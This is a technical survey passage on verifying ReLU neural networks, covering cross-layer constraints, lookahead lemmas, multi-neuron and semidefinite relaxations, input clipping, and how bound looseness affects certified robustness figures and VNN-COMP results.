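A verifier can also look for relations between neuron states before the search uses them. In the running example, u₂ and p₁ both take x as input. Fixing u₂ as active restricts x to [0, 1], so p₁ must also be active. Such an implication from one ReLU step to a later one is a cut on only two states, z₀ ≤ z₁, where z₁ is now the state of p₁.

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presents Venus, a verifier built on relations of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, Venus turns dependencies between neurons into specialised cuts and passes them to a mixed-integer solver. Zhou and colleagues note that these cuts resemble the ones in BICCOS, but that Venus does not derive them from proved subproblems and cannot shorten them.

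Venus2, a later version, proved 17 properties on oval21, more than any 2021 competition entry. But on the MNIST network in the table above, it certified only 35.5% of images, about half of β-CROWN's figure. Venus2 also uses a different solver, so neither result shows how much the dependencies themselves contribute.

Two papers from July 2026 obtain facts about neuron states by lookahead, which means trying a split before committing to it. The first, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), mainly uses lookahead to choose the next neuron to split. But a trial split also gives bounds on other neurons, and if a neuron has the same state in both cases of the split, it has that state everywhere.

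For example, if a neuron with input u₁ − 2u₂ − 1.5 is added to the running example, it is always inactive, because its input equals −0.5 − |x|. DeepPoly doesn't detect this with either of its usual lower lines for u₂. The line u₂ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound of x − 0.5 on the input, and the line u₂ ≥ x gives −x − 0.5. Each bound can reach 0.5. After a trial split on u₂, the input is at most −0.5 in each case, so the verifier can fix the neuron as inactive for the rest of the search. A linear program with both lower lines would also have found this, so the fact is not cross-layer. Lookahead can recover precision that a fast method loses within a layer, as well as precision lost between layers.

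Davis and colleagues tested this way of fixing neurons in Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs and combines logical search with linear programming. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, fixing neurons cut the average time from 147.6 to 114.9 seconds, but Marabou solved 80 problems either way. On a second benchmark, Marabou again solved the same number with and without the change, and fixing neurons made it slightly slower.

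They did not use this step in α,β-CROWN, arguing that its bounds can become looser after a split and that fixing neurons would then be unsound. That seems too cautious. Each trial bound is valid in its own case, so the looser of the two is valid everywhere, and a verifier can keep its old bound whenever that is tighter. The second paper, by two of the same researchers, proves that combining the cases is sound and uses this step in both verifiers.

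### Learning lemmas during the search

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) uses lookahead only to collect facts. For each unstable neuron, the verifier runs one quick bound computation with the neuron fixed as active and another with it fixed as inactive. If one state is impossible, the neuron must be in the other. Otherwise, the verifier records every other neuron whose state has become certain.

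Applying this by hand to the running example gives a few implications. If u₂ is inactive, then p₁ and p₃ are inactive and p₂ and p₄ are active. If u₂ is active, then p₁ is active and p₂ is inactive.

A SAT solver, a program that solves logical formulas, can combine these facts. If p₃ is active, u₂ must be active, because p₃ is inactive whenever u₂ is inactive. And if u₂ is active, so is p₁. The verifier can therefore discard any subproblem in which p₃ is active and p₁ is inactive, without computing a bound. This relation is between two neurons in the same ReLU step, but both implications behind it involve u₂, which is in an earlier step.

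These implications are cuts on two states, so they cannot raise the first bound in the running example. Davis and Wu use them to prune subproblems and fix neurons during the search. They also use them to shorten longer cuts, in two stages:

- **Using the implications alone.** If some of the states in a cut imply another, the verifier drops the implied one. If following implications from the cut's states leads to a contradiction, at most two of those states are responsible, and the cut shrinks to these.
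- **Using the network.** If the implications do not shorten the cut enough, the verifier fixes its states one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most in the first round of lookahead. It recomputes the bounds after each step. Once the fixed states are impossible together, they form a shorter cut.

The verifier adds shortened cuts to its collection of facts. If a cut fixes a neuron's state for the whole problem, the verifier can repeat the lookahead with that state and may find more implications.

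Davis and Wu added all of this to versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already learn from proved subproblems. α,β-CROWN does this with BICCOS, and Marabou with PICID, which finds a contradictory weighted sum of the subproblem's inequalities and keeps only the splits needed for the contradiction. The table gives the number of properties proved, excluding problems where a tool found a counterexample.

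| Verifier and benchmark | Before | With learned lemmas | Share of time spent on lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marabou, ACASXu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 99 | 124 | 2.6% |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 | 19.2% |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text classification) | 242 | 266 | under 0.1% |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 0.2% |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 0.4% |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 2.0% |
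| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 6.0% |

In Marabou, the number of ACASXu problems that timed out fell from 40 to 15. On SafeNLP, however, Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples, so the total number of solved problems rose by only three. Davis and Wu attribute the drop in counterexamples to a change in search order, which can delay the subproblem that contains a counterexample.

Adding the lemmas to α,β-CROWN let it solve nine of the 88 problems that had timed out across the four benchmarks. On CIFAR CNN-B-Adv, the lemmas cut the average number of subproblems from about 9,100 to 2,650, but the average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds, probably because the GPU processes many subproblems at once. On TinyImageNet, the number of subproblems rose slightly.

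These are the most recent figures for BICCOS, but its baseline here is weaker than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. They verified 109 of 200 images (54.5%) on CIFAR CNN-B-Adv with a time limit of 200 seconds, while Davis and Wu's baseline verified 95 despite a longer limit of 350 seconds. This 14-image gap between two runs of nominally the same method is much larger than the two images that the lemmas added, so the gains are only meaningful within each table.

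Davis and Wu's main comparison switches all the lemma techniques on or off together, so it doesn't show whether pruning, fixing neurons or shortening cuts has the largest effect. It also doesn't separate the effect of implications between ReLU steps from that of implications within one step, because the lookahead records every neuron whose state becomes certain, whichever layer it is in.

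## Tighter bounds without constraints across layers

A verifier can find the exact range of the running example without a cross-layer constraint if it bounds the output separately for negative and positive inputs. It can also rewrite the network, pass more information from each layer to the next, or use the property it is trying to prove to shrink the input region.

### Splitting the problem into cases

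Splitting the input interval at x = 0 is the same as splitting on the state of u₂. Each half then contains only one of the two straight segments of the bent path.

- **For x in [−1, 0]**, u₂ is 0 and all four p neurons are stable, so the network reduces to y = 1 − 2x, which ranges over [1, 3].
- **For x in [0, 1]**, u₂ equals x, p₁ = x and p₂ = 0, but p₃ and p₄ are unstable because u₂ crosses 0.5.

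For positive inputs, the outputs of the second ReLU step still trace a bent path. This does not loosen the bounds because only a weighted sum follows, and P₁ again returns [1, 3]. The lower bound for the whole interval is the smaller of the two lower bounds, which is 1, the true minimum.

A separate triangle for each ReLU is also enough. For positive inputs, p₁ = u₂ and p₄ ≥ 0.5 − u₂, so y ≥ 2(u₂ + 0.5 − u₂) = 1. On the whole interval, this calculation needed the cross-layer inequality p₁ ≥ u₂. Within each half, the network up to (u₁, u₂) is affine, so single-layer constraints already imply that inequality.

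Mao and colleagues prove a general version for convex polytopes inside the input region X whose outputs together make up f(X). If each polytope's image is still a convex polytope after every affine map that follows a ReLU step, then the smallest of P₁'s lower bounds over the polytopes is the true minimum, and the largest of its upper bounds is the true maximum.

The proof applies the earlier result that P₁ is exact when every layer's reachable set is convex. That result also requires convexity after each ReLU step, which fails for positive inputs in the running example. Convexity after each affine step is enough, however, because an affine map sends the convex hull of a set to the convex hull of its image. If that image is already convex, the map sends every point the hull added at the ReLU step to a reachable value.

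Mao and colleagues also call the condition necessary, which is true only for a guarantee that covers every possible choice of later layers. In the running example, P₁ was exact without any split when |u₂ + 0.5| replaced |u₂ − 0.5|, even though the path was still bent.

### Counting the cases

Mao and colleagues then compare how many cases P₁ and a single-neuron relaxation need. Their branch-and-bound procedure splits on unstable neurons until the relaxation's bounds are guaranteed to be exact in every remaining case. They count a single-neuron relaxation's bounds as guaranteed exact only when all neurons are stable, and P₁'s once every layer's reachable set is convex, which can happen earlier. They prove that, under the worst order of splits, P₁ never needs more final cases than a single-neuron relaxation.

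In the proof, every case that P₁ splits contains an unstable neuron, so the single-neuron procedure can make the same splits. It then keeps splitting until all neurons are stable, which can only add cases.

The paper's introduction says P₁'s count is strictly lower, but the proposition proves only that it is no higher. In the running example both counts are three, with cuts at x = 0 and x = 0.5. P₁'s bounds on the positive half are already exact, but its stopping rule makes it split that half again because the path after the second ReLU step is bent.

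The difference is much larger for the network that computes the maximum of d inputs in [0, 1], two at a time. Let mᵢ be the maximum of the first i inputs. The i-th unstable neuron computes ReLU(mᵢ − xᵢ₊₁), and every combination of states of these d − 1 neurons occurs for some input. The single-neuron procedure therefore ends with 2^(d−1) cases, or 1,048,576 for 21 inputs. P₁ needs one case because every layer's reachable set is convex.

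This exponential gap depends on the order of the splits and on the stopping rule. Suppose the verifier only has to prove that the maximum never exceeds 1, and it splits on the neuron closest to the output first:

1. If that neuron is inactive, the output is the last input, x_d, which is at most 1. This case is proved.
2. If the neuron is active, the output is the maximum of the other d − 1 inputs, and the verifier repeats the step on this smaller problem.

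This takes d cases, or 21 for 21 inputs. Starting from the input end leaves a smaller maximum problem in both halves, and the triangle relaxation can't prove either until the last split, so the verifier needs all 2^(d−1) cases. On this network, choosing the right neuron to split saves almost as many cases as switching to P₁.

Having fewer cases also doesn't guarantee a shorter running time. Computing P₁ is intractable in the worst case. Mao and colleagues outline a general algorithm, but it has to divide the non-convex image of a region into convex parts, and they leave a practical version to future work.

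### Multi-neuron constraints within each case

MN-BaB, the verifier that GCP-CROWN outperformed in the experiments above, uses multi-neuron constraints in its branch-and-bound subproblems. It is a counterexample to Mao and colleagues' claim that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations for their subproblems. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) explains that MN-BaB gives each multi-neuron constraint a nonnegative multiplier, as GCP-CROWN does with its cuts, and adjusts the multipliers in every subproblem.

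MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose the next split. A positive multiplier means the current bound depends on that constraint, so MN-BaB prioritizes neurons with a large weighted influence on such constraints. The final version also accounts for how much computation each split would need.

Ferrari and colleagues tested these components on two image classifiers with the same architecture. ResNet6-B was trained with stronger regularisation than ResNet6-A, which usually makes a network easier to verify. The table shows how many of the first 100 test images they verified and the average time per image.

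| Version | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No splitting, single-neuron constraints | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| No splitting, multi-neuron constraints | 39 (13.2 s) | 61 (4.1 s) |
| Standard splitting, single-neuron constraints | 42 (247.1 s) | 61 (78.3 s) |
| Standard splitting, multi-neuron constraints | 47 (212.8 s) | 63 (65.5 s) |
| Both new splitting rules, multi-neuron constraints | 55 (170.7 s) | 67 (37.8 s) |
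| Upper limit from attacks | 75 | 71 |

Multi-neuron constraints reduced the number of subproblems needed to reach the same bound by two to three orders of magnitude, but the average time on ResNet6-A fell by only 14% with standard splitting. Each subproblem took longer, and images that timed out dominated the average.

The paper attributes a 20% increase in verified images on ResNet6-A to the constraints, but the two versions whose results match this figure also differ in their splitting rules. When both versions use standard splitting, the constraints raise the number of verified images from 42 to 47, or 12%. The abstract reports up to 28% more verified images than earlier methods, which corresponds to an increase from 18 to 23 on a larger network.

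On the small, established MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, a verifier that combines multi-neuron constraints with a mixed-integer program proved more than any of the branch-and-bound tools. MN-BaB had an advantage on the larger networks, where the mixed-integer program became too slow.

### Using the property to shrink the input region

A verifier can also improve its constraints by assuming that the property is false. To prove that y > 0.5 in the running example, it assumes y ≤ 0.5 and checks which inputs the layer-local constraints still allow.

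For negative x, the constraints p₂ ≥ −x, p₄ ≥ 0.5 − u₂ and u₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 give y ≥ −3x, so any counterexample must have x ≥ −1/6. For positive x, p₁ ≥ x gives y ≥ 2x, so any counterexample must have x ≤ 1/4. Together, these bounds restrict counterexamples to [−1/6, 1/4].

The verifier now rebuilds the triangle for u₂ on this smaller interval. The new chord is

u₂ ≤ 0.6x + 0.1,

so at x = 0 the largest allowed value of u₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The rebuilt constraints give y ≥ 0.8, which contradicts y ≤ 0.5. The property therefore holds on the whole interval, and the verifier has used neither a split nor a cross-layer constraint.

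This doesn't contradict the lemma that later layers cannot shrink the set of values that P₁ allows at an earlier layer, because the lemma only covers a single pass in which every later constraint holds for all exact runs from that set. The assumption y ≤ 0.5 doesn't hold for all of those runs. It fails on every real run, which is what the verifier is trying to prove.

The verifier needs both the assumption and the rebuilding step. If it only adds y ≤ 0.5 to the original linear program, the assignment with x = 0 and y = 0 still satisfies every constraint. Rebuilding the triangle for a smaller input interval excludes that assignment.

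The verifier can prove stronger properties with more rounds. To prove y > 0.9, it shrinks the interval to [−0.3, 0.45], then to about [−0.08, 0.33], and then to about [−0.01, 0.08], where the lower bound on y is 0.985. In this example, the verifier can prove any target below the true minimum of 1 in a finite number of rounds, because each round after the first moves the right end of the interval by at least half the distance between the target and 1.

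### How Clip-and-Verify uses these constraints

Repeating this process for every neuron in a large network would take a lot of computation. Because hidden neurons greatly outnumber outputs, branch-and-bound verifiers often compute the hidden neurons' ranges once and keep them for the whole search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) shows how to update these ranges using results the verifier already has.

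Back-substitution bounds each neuron by a linear function of the input. For the output, this function separates inputs that the verifier has already proved safe from those that might contain a counterexample. For a split neuron, it gives a linear condition that every input in that case must satisfy. Clip-and-Verify stores these functions and uses them in two ways:

- **Relaxed clipping** finds the smallest box around the inputs that satisfy a condition. A formula gives each new side directly. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored functions on the smaller box.
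- **Complete clipping** keeps the condition itself and bounds selected neurons over the part of the box that satisfies it. With one condition, this reduces to finding the best value of a single multiplier, which sorting solves exactly. With several, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time.

A two-input version of the running example shows the difference between relaxed and complete clipping. Let x = (x₁ − x₂)/2, with x₁ and x₂ each in [−1, 1]. The condition −1/6 ≤ x ≤ 1/4 now describes a diagonal strip. The smallest box around the strip is the whole square, so relaxed clipping does not tighten the input bounds. Complete clipping bounds x directly and recovers [−1/6, 1/4].

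Split conditions can also tighten bounds. When the verifier split the original running example on p₃ but kept the old triangles, the lower bound stayed at 0 in both halves. However, the split conditions also narrow the range of x. If p₃ is active, u₂ is at least 0.5, and the chord u₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 gives x ≥ 0. On [0, 1], u₂ equals x, so x is at least 0.5. The network is affine there, with y = 4x − 1 ≥ 1. If p₃ is inactive, x is at most 0.5, and the rebuilt triangle raises the lower bound from 0 to 1/3.

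On one network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, re-evaluating the stored functions took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a new back-substitution pass. For complete clipping, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues found that their GPU method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and had similar errors.

The next table shows the number of subproblems and the total time on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. The relaxed version also clips after each split instead of before it.

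| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACASXu (collision avoidance) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| LSNC (neural controllers) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always gives the fewest subproblems but is not always the fastest. On NN4Sys, it removes only 7% more subproblems than relaxed clipping and takes more than twice as long. On LSNC, removing 96% of the subproblems saves only about a quarter of the time. Clipping raised the number of properties proved by only one, on ACASXu, because almost all of the properties were already provable without it.

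Clipping helps more on harder problems. In one test of a drone controller's stability, the verifier without clipping failed to finish in three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a version with a larger operating region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

Clipping also combines with the cuts described in the previous section. On cifar100-2024, adding clipping raises the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 with β-CROWN and from 121 to 131 with BICCOS. On tinyimagenet-2024, it rises from 135 to 140 with β-CROWN and from 138 to 144 with BICCOS. CPLEX cuts had not helped on these large networks. On all six small CIFAR networks, however, CPLEX cuts without clipping certify more images than clipping without cuts. On CNN-A-Mix, for example, the cuts certify 47.5% of images, compared with 43% for clipping.

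### Rewriting the network

The current proof of Mao and colleagues' theorem that every network has an equivalent on which P₁ is exact adds a short block at the end of the network. The block clips the output to its true range. If the true minimum is m and the true maximum is n, the block computes

c(y) = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves y unchanged between m and n, so the new network computes the same function on the input region. For the running example, the block is

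c(y) = 1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 3).

P₁ still allows the unreachable pair (1, 0.5) and still allows y = 0 before the block. The block turns that 0 into 1, so P₁ returns exactly [1, 3].

In general, P₁ has to treat the block's two ReLUs jointly. Their inputs differ by n − m, so their outputs differ by between 0 and n − m. These inequalities are linear and involve a single ReLU step, so P₁ contains them no matter how loose its bounds on y were before the block.

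Separate triangles can lose this relation. Suppose the true range is [1, 3] but the earlier constraints allow y anywhere in [0, 4]. At y = 3, the chord of ReLU(y − 1) allows 2.25, while ReLU(y − 3) may be 0, so the clipped output could be as high as 3.25. The same kind of error could make it as low as 0.75.

The construction is circular as a verification method because it needs the exact minimum and maximum in advance. Clipping at a guessed lower limit instead leaves the function unchanged only if the network never goes below that limit, which is what the verifier would have to prove. The clipping levels also depend on the input region, so verifying 200 images could require 200 rewritten networks.

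For every continuous piecewise linear function and every convex polytope of inputs, the theorem guarantees that some ReLU network computes the function there and has exact P₁ bounds. Single-neuron relaxations can't match this, since Baader and colleagues showed that the triangle relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. Mao and colleagues therefore suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations might work better than with single-neuron ones. They haven't tested this, and the theorem does not show that training would find such networks.

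### Passing products of values between layers

P₁ tells each layer which values the previous one may output. A semidefinite relaxation also keeps track of the products of pairs of values. It describes s = ReLU(t) by

s ≥ 0,  s ≥ t,  s(s − t) = 0.

The last equation forces s to be either 0 or t. It is quadratic in s and t but linear in the products s² and st, so the verifier gives each product its own variable and puts these variables in a matrix. The matrix of products from a real run has rank one, a condition that is not convex. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, so the value the matrix implies for the square of a weighted sum is never negative.

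Products of variables can show that a point is an average of runs rather than a single real run. The runs from x = −1 and x = 1 give u₂ = 0 and u₂ = 1. Averaging them gives 0.5 for both u₂ and u₂², but a real run with u₂ = 0.5 would have u₂² = 0.25.

Even so, the standard semidefinite relaxation returns a lower bound of 0 on the running example. We can show this by taking the runs from −1 and 1, setting all four p values to 0 in both, and averaging the values and products. The result satisfies every constraint. The altered runs violate only the requirement that each p be at least its input, and the relaxation applies this requirement to the averages, which meet it because all four p values and their inputs average to 0.

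Adding the product constraint (p₁ − x)u₂ ≥ 0 would exclude this assignment. The constraint holds on real runs because p₁ − x and u₂ are both nonnegative. In the assignment, every product involving p₁ is 0 and x·u₂ is 0.5, so (p₁ − x)u₂ is −0.5.

Optimising over one large matrix for the whole network is slow. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a chain of smaller matrices and adds the triangle relaxation's chords. The paper counts an affine map and its ReLU step as one layer, so the first small matrix covers the network's input and the outputs of the first ReLU step, and each later one covers the outputs of two successive ReLU steps. Neighbouring matrices must have the same entries for the values they share and for all products of those values.

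They prove that this method, LayerSDP, gives the same bound as a single network-wide matrix with the same constraints. This is because none of the constraints uses products between more distant layers, and if the small matrices agree where they overlap, one can always fill in those products so that the full matrix is positive semidefinite. Adding new constraints on these products could still tighten the bound.

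The faster version, FastSDP, requires neighbouring matrices to agree on values but not on products. The table gives the percentage of 100 MNIST images verified on four networks.

| Network | Triangle relaxation | FastSDP | LayerSDP | Upper limit from attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 layers of 100 neurons | 21 | 24 | 75 | 91 |
| 9 layers of 100 neurons | 18 | 18 | 35 | 86 |
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 30 | 33 | 92 | 96 |
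| 9 layers of 200 neurons | 27 | 27 | 42 | 91 |

Without shared products, the semidefinite method's bounds are barely tighter than the triangle relaxation's. Most of LayerSDP's improvement on these networks therefore comes from the products that consecutive matrices share.

LayerSDP is much looser on the nine-layer networks, although the perturbation sizes are the same for each width. This fits the theoretical result that semidefinite relaxations can be exact for one hidden layer but become loose for several, which *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) attributes to a 2020 paper by R. Zhang. Lan and colleagues add further constraints to LayerSDP and combine it with branch-and-bound, which can in principle reduce the remaining error to zero.

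### Comparing the costs

The amount of computation required is easier to compare on a network made of six separate copies of the running example. Each copy has its own input in [−1, 1], and the network adds the six outputs to get Y. The true minimum of Y is 6, P₁'s lower bound is 0, and the verifier has to prove Y > 3.

- **Cross-layer constraints.** Adding p₁ ≥ u₂ for each copy takes six inequalities, and one linear program then returns exactly 6.
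- **Splitting.** Splitting a copy's u₂ raises the lower bound by 1 in both halves. The verifier must split four copies in every branch to exceed 3, which gives 16 cases. Proving the exact minimum takes 64.
- **Using the property.** Assuming Y ≤ 3 removes no inputs. Any one copy can reach 3 while the constraints allow the other five to be 0, so every input interval stays at [−1, 1].
- **Rewriting.** The clipping block needs two more ReLUs, but the verifier must already know that the minimum is 6.
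- **Semidefinite relaxation.** The bound is still 0, because the averaged assignment works in all six copies at once.

Splitting and clipping are much more effective together. After one split, the split copy contributes at least 1 in each half. Assuming Y ≤ 3 then limits each of the other inputs to [−2/3, 3/4], and the rebuilt constraints give Y ≥ 2.47. Another round of clipping raises this lower bound to about 4.78, which completes the proof. The proof needs two cases instead of 16.

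On real networks, the semidefinite method needs by far the most time per bound. LayerSDP took 8 to 36 minutes per image on a CPU for the four networks in the table above, though it was five to eleven times faster than the earlier method with a single network-wide matrix. On the seven small image classifiers, β-CROWN with clipping averaged 0.6 to 8 seconds per image it verified. These times come from different networks and hardware, and β-CROWN's averages exclude images it failed to verify, so they show only the rough scale of the difference.

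## What looser bounds do to certified robustness figures

Studies of robust networks usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust within a stated perturbation size. An input counts if all its margin bounds are above zero by any amount. Looser bounds can therefore leave the figure unchanged or remove many inputs from the count, depending on how close the original bounds were to zero.

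### From a bound to a certificate

Let m be the smallest margin that any allowed perturbation of an input produces, and let b be the verifier's lower bound on m. If the verifier is sound, b ≤ m. A fragile input has m ≤ 0, so b ≤ 0 and the input gets no certificate, however loose the bound is. If b ≤ 0 < m, the input is robust, but the verifier returns "unknown".

Loose bounds can make certified accuracy too low but never too high, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper limit, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the network's prediction. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that input, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed.

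The certified radius of an input is the largest perturbation size at which the verifier can still prove that the input is robust. In the running example, suppose the input is x = 0, perturbed inputs range over [−e, e], and robustness requires y > 0.5. The true output is at least 1 for every real x, so the requirement holds at every radius.

P₁ cannot prove this. For e up to 1, the chord of u₂ is u₂ ≤ (x + e)/2, which allows u₂ = e/2 at x = 0. The output there can be as low as 2(0.5 − e/2) = 1 − e. Moving away from x = 0 adds 2|x| to y and lowers the other term by at most |x|, so no other point gives a lower output. P₁'s lower bound is therefore 1 − e, and certification stops at e = 0.5.

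Coarser methods stop earlier. Interval bounds give p₄ ≥ 0.5 − e and nothing better than zero for the other three neurons, so y ≥ 1 − 2e and the certified radius is 0.25. DeepPoly gets the same radius with either of its usual lower lines for p₁. With the intermediate line p₁ ≥ x/2, which is also valid, it gets

y ≥ 2p₁ + 2p₄ ≥ x + 1 − (x + e) = 1 − e,

which matches P₁. Tools such as α,β-CROWN find lines like this by adjusting the slope with gradient ascent. No slope can take the radius past 0.5, but the cross-layer inequality p₁ ≥ u₂ proves y ≥ 1 for every e and so removes the limit entirely.

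Certified accuracy can change abruptly with the perturbation size. Suppose a test set consists of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. At a perturbation size of 0.49, P₁ certifies all five inputs. At 0.6, its lower bounds are about 0.67, 0.47, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.67, so it certifies only the outer two. The bound for the middle input falls by only 0.11, but certified accuracy drops from 100% to 40%. True robust accuracy is 100% at both perturbation sizes.

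### What the best triangle bounds achieved in 2019

Salman and colleagues tested whether low certified accuracy came from shortcuts in the fast verifiers of the time or from the triangle relaxation itself. Those verifiers used a single lower line for each ReLU and rough ranges for its input. The 2019 experiments removed both shortcuts. For every neuron, a solver computed the lowest and highest input that the triangles in earlier layers allowed. It then solved one more linear program for each rival label. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes.

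Salman and colleagues call this the optimal layer-wise relaxation. It is weaker than P₁ because it gives each ReLU its own triangle. Verifiers based on the dual problem look for the best multipliers for the network's equations instead of the worst assignment of values. Salman and colleagues also proved that these verifiers cannot get a better bound than this relaxation does.

They compared these bounds with three other methods: a fast verifier by Wong and Kolter, a gradient-based attack called PGD, and a mixed-integer solver with a 3,600-second time limit. The table converts their error rates on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into percentages of test images certified. The upper limit comes from counterexamples that the mixed-integer solver found.

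| Network and training | ReLU steps | ε | Fast verifier | Best triangle bound | Mixed-integer solver | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP-A, adversarial | 1 | 0.1 | 32.5 | 39.9 | 69.2 | 85.6 |
| MLP-B, adversarial | 2 | 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 83.8 |
| MLP-B, normal | 2 | 0.02 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| MLP-B, certified | 2 | 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| MLP-B, certified | 2 | 0.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 40.2 |

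Adversarial training trains the network on images perturbed by an attack, while certified training minimizes a loss computed from a verifier's bounds, here those of Wong and Kolter's method.

Removing the shortcuts raised the adversarially trained MLP-B's certified accuracy by about ten percentage points. The mixed-integer solver certified another 27 points, even though it ran out of time on some images. On the network with certified training at ε = 0.1, the solver finished every image, and the best triangle bound was within three points of the true figure.

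Salman and colleagues also measured certified radii for ten images from each of two datasets. On MNIST, the smallest perturbation the attack found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with normal or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times the radius for networks with certified training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times the radius for all the networks. Randomly initialised networks gave similar results, so the looseness does not depend on anything learned in training.

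These ratios can overstate the looseness, because the attack may miss the nearest counterexample. On the network with certified training at ε = 0.1, PGD found failures on 13.4% of images, while the true figure was 14.5%.

### How much of the gap cross-layer constraints could close

Salman and colleagues suggest three causes of the gap. The relaxation treats each ReLU over its own range and so discards correlations between neurons in the same layer. It computes those ranges one layer after another, so errors accumulate with depth. It also loses precision at every unstable neuron, and branch-and-bound could reduce this loss by splitting those neurons. They mention methods that relax an affine map together with its ReLU step, but they do not single out relations between different ReLU steps in their list of causes.

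P₁'s bound separates the two kinds of loss. Joint treatment within each layer can recover the gap between the triangle bound and P₁'s bound. Closing the remaining gap, between P₁'s bound and the true minimum, requires cross-layer constraints or another remedy such as splitting.

Both kinds of loss can occur in one network. Adding ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) to the output of the running example on [−1, 1], with the two values carried separately through the second ReLU step, leaves the true minimum at 1. Separate triangles give a lower bound of −0.5, because at x = 0 they allow the added difference to be −0.5 and the original output to be 0. P₁ forces the two added values to be equal, so its bound is 0. Joint treatment within layers thus removes 0.5 of the total error of 1.5, and cross-layer constraints remove the other 1.

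MLP-A in the table has only one hidden layer, so missing constraints between ReLU layers cannot explain any of the gap between its true robust accuracy and the triangle figure. The whole gap comes from treating neurons separately, because P₁ is exact for networks with one hidden layer. The gap is at least 29 points, since the mixed-integer solver certified 69.2% of images and the triangle relaxation certified 39.9%.

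MLP-B has two ReLU steps, so cross-layer constraints can matter there, and its gap is at least 27 points. The MLP-A result shows that loss of tightness within layers can produce a gap that large on its own, but not that it does so in MLP-B, which has two layers of 100 neurons instead of one layer of 500.

Salman and colleagues did not compute P₁'s bounds, so their results don't show how much of MLP-B's gap comes from missing cross-layer constraints. The experiments with MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS don't isolate the effect of those missing constraints either.

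### What the leading tools rely on

The best verifiers now combine quick, fairly loose bounds with a lot of splitting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN was the first to include Clip-and-Verify.

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track, each worth up to 100 points. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the top four tools:

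| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Main techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | Linear bounds, branch-and-bound, cuts |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, branch-and-bound, mixed-integer solving |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | Relaxed bounds, learning from impossible combinations of neuron states |

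A zonotope is a convex set whose points are a centre plus bounded multiples of a few fixed directions, so its image under an affine map is quick to compute. Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

α,β-CROWN's developers are the only ones among the four to list cutting planes as a main technique. Vibecheck nevertheless solved 98% as many problems. This suggests that explicit cross-layer cuts aren't necessary for strong results on most of these benchmarks, but the comparison can't show how much the cuts add, because the tools differ in many other ways. Vibecheck also calls a mixed-integer solver, which can generate cuts internally.

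SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, shows how much linear bounds can prove without splitting. It runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with tuned ones. It proved 544 properties, about 27% as many as α,β-CROWN. The share varied widely between benchmarks. SuperSimple proved 120 properties on a set of malware classifiers, against 121 for α,β-CROWN, but none on cifar100-2024, against 127.

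Some of that difference comes from how the benchmarks were built. The cifar100-2024 benchmark excludes images that a basic linear bound could already certify, so the share of problems solved there is not a certified accuracy, which has to include those images. SuperSimple also ran on CPUs, so it may have run out of time on the larger networks.

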